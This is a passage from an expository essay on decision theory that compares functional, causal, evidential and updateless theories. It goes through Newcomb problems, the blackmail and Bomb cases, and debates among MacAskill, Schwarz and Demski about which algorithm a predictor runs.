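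FDT differs from CDT in two ways. It evaluates rules without conditioning on observations, which MacDermott and colleagues call being updateless. It also uses a graph of logical dependence, in which setting the agent's rule changes every other program compiled from the same code. MacDermott and colleagues vary the two features separately and get six theories.

| Theory | Newcomb | Transparent Newcomb | Twin prisoner's dilemma |
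|---|---|---|---|
| EDT | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| CDT | both boxes | both boxes | defect |
| FDT that conditions on observations | one box | both boxes | cooperate |
| Updateless EDT | one box | one box | cooperate |
| Updateless CDT | one box | one box | defect |
| FDT | one box | one box | cooperate |

The first two problems can't distinguish FDT from updateless CDT, because the predictor studies the agent and the agent's rule is a physical cause of the prediction. Only the twins problem can, since changing one twin's rule has no physical effect on the other's. A high score in both of Newcomb's problems is therefore at best an argument for choosing rules in advance. It doesn't support FDT's more controversial idea, that an agent controls an abstract algorithm. None of the three problems distinguishes FDT from updateless EDT, which MacDermott and colleagues think is probably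 an adequate substitute.

They also find that the graphs differ in how an agent could learn them. CDT's probabilities could in principle come from a randomised experiment in which an outsider assigns acts that no predictor could have foreseen, but nobody has described an experiment that would reveal the effects of changing an algorithm's output everywhere it runs. Updateless EDT avoids this problem because it needs only observed correlations.

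### Schwarz's objections

Schwarz calls some of FDT's recommendations insane. Suppose someone can avoid ruin by paying a blackmailer $1 and will never face a similar situation again. He thinks they should obviously pay. FDT recommends refusing because people who refuse are less likely to receive such threats, but this person has already received one.

A commenter replied that an FDT agent could never receive the threat from a perfect predictor, so the example is impossible. Schwarz answered that he meant a very reliable but imperfect predictor. Someone else argued that the person holding the letter might exist only in the blackmailer's reasoning. Schwarz said he was sure he was real. The argument is more plausible if the blackmailer runs a conscious simulation, but then a CDT agent would also have to consider that it might be simulated.

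In his other main example, a person values existing, even miserably, but knows that having children would make their life miserable. They have reason to think their father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT recommended having no children, this person would probably not exist, so FDT tells them to have children and be miserable. CDT agents in this position have much better lives. The commenter objected that if every ancestor had reasoned this way, the chain could never have started. Schwarz had assumed only that the father probably followed FDT, and he saw no meaningful sense in which FDT agents do better here, even on average.

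He also points out that agents can get many of FDT's benefits by caring about different things. A CDT agent who would enjoy exposing a blackmailer is a poor target for blackmail, and one who cares about her twin's prison sentence as much as her own will cooperate. That would help someone designing an agent, but it changes what the agent wants, so it doesn't show what a purely selfish twin should do.

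A more technical objection is that FDT requires supposing that its output is different from what it really is. Mathematicians often suppose something false, such as that there is a largest prime, in order to derive a contradiction. The same kind of reasoning would show that if FDT had recommended two-boxing, the opaque box would have been empty and would also have contained a million dollars and a round square. Probabilities based on such a supposition would not obey the usual laws. Schwarz suggests that the agent could instead suppose "I am the kind of agent who takes both boxes", which might have been true. Demski thinks that logical induction partly answers the worry about probability, because an inductor can give sensible probabilities to statements before it has worked out all their consequences. So far, however, it has only produced conditional probabilities closer to EDT's than to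 the ones FDT needs.

### Bomb

MacAskill offers a case in which he considers FDT's recommendation worse than anything CDT or EDT recommends. An agent must take one of two open boxes. Taking Right costs $100. Left contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death. A long-dead predictor simulated the agent and put a bomb in Left only if she predicted the agent would take Right. She errs once in a trillion trillion cases, and she left a note saying she had predicted Right. The agent is the last person in the universe, so nobody else will respond to its choice.

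FDT recommends Left because it evaluates the choice as a policy, judged in advance. Taking Right always costs $100, while taking Left is free unless the predictor errs. Left is therefore better unless the agent values its life at more than 100 trillion trillion dollars. MacAskill thinks this recommendation violates the basic principle that an agent who is certain of each act's outcome should choose the act with the best outcome.

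Demski compares the agent to a gambler who has lost a bet at odds of a trillion trillion to one and complains that the bet was irrational. In his view, anyone who states a decision problem should specify how agents get into it and score them over that whole process. If the problem were only a choice between a bomb and a $100 fee, FDT would take Right too. MacAskill's principle is based on what the agent now knows, while Demski's is based on the probabilities before the prediction, so this is again the disagreement about scores. Another 2026 essay, *Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"*, says the debate has reached an impasse.

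Another commenter noticed that the story doesn't specify what the simulation sees, which can change the answer. If the simulated agent sees no bomb, it will take Left. A real agent who sees a bomb then knows that the predictor made a mistake. UDT also recommends Right in this case, because the policy "take Left unless there is a bomb" almost always costs nothing and never kills anyone. If the simulated agent does see a bomb, the real agent can't tell whether it is the simulation. An agent that cares only about itself could then take Right, reasoning that Left is fatal if it is real and that its choice doesn't matter if it is simulated. UDT can't represent this kind of selfishness, because it ranks whole histories of the world without marking which person in them is the agent. The recommendation to take Left despite the bomb therefore requires both a simulation that sees the bomb and an agent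 that cares about its copies' outcomes as much as its own.

### Which algorithm a predictor runs

Applying FDT requires knowing which things depend on the agent's algorithm, but MacAskill argues that most predictors don't run or represent that algorithm. If Scots tend to take one box and the English two, a predictor could do better than chance just by asking where someone comes from. An FDT agent would apparently take both boxes in this case, as it would against Neal's category predictor. FDT would then lose much of its motivation, because the original appeal of one-boxing had nothing to do with how the predictor works.

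Demski is willing to accept two-boxing against some crude predictors. He also suggests that the correlation may have a reason behind it. If a tenth of Scots two-box because of a fairy tale they heard as children, someone influenced by the same tale might regard their own choice as settling what that tenth do, though that tenth would probably be too few people to change the prediction.

MacAskill argues that predictors can resemble agents to any degree, so at some point a tiny physical change must switch FDT's recommendation. Demski replies that every theory based on expected value has such switching points. An act worth 0.999 loses to one worth 1, and a slight change can reverse their order. Small changes in an agent's beliefs about causes can also switch CDT's recommendation. Demski's reply answers the complaint about sudden jumps, but it doesn't explain why it should matter whether a correlation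 runs through something that reasons about the agent.

The most basic objection is that there may be no fact about which algorithm a physical system runs. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that prints a minus sign exactly where an ordinary one prints none. If the sign means "negative" there, the calculator works out the sum and reverses its sign, but if it means "positive", the calculator runs the same algorithm as ours in a different notation. The physical process is the same either way, so he thinks that which algorithm it runs, and therefore what FDT recommends, depends on an arbitrary interpretation. Under a loose enough interpretation, part of the US economy might run the agent's algorithm, and the agent would have to imagine the economy changing with its choice.

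Demski agrees that a good account must exclude the economy, and that nobody has one yet. He thinks we need such facts anyway, for example to tell whether a system is suffering, if suffering depends on what the system computes. He would also accept a partly subjective answer, since Bayesians already accept that the probabilities in a decision problem are subjective.

The agents that search for proofs avoid part of this problem. Such an agent tries to prove what "A() returns 1" implies about the payoff, so it doesn't need to determine whether the predictor runs the same algorithm. If the predictor's program always printed the agent's answer with the sign reversed, and the world program read that output correctly, the agent could still prove that one-boxing leads to a full box. But somebody has to write the world program, and deciding which program correctly describes a physical predictor raises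 MacAskill's question again.
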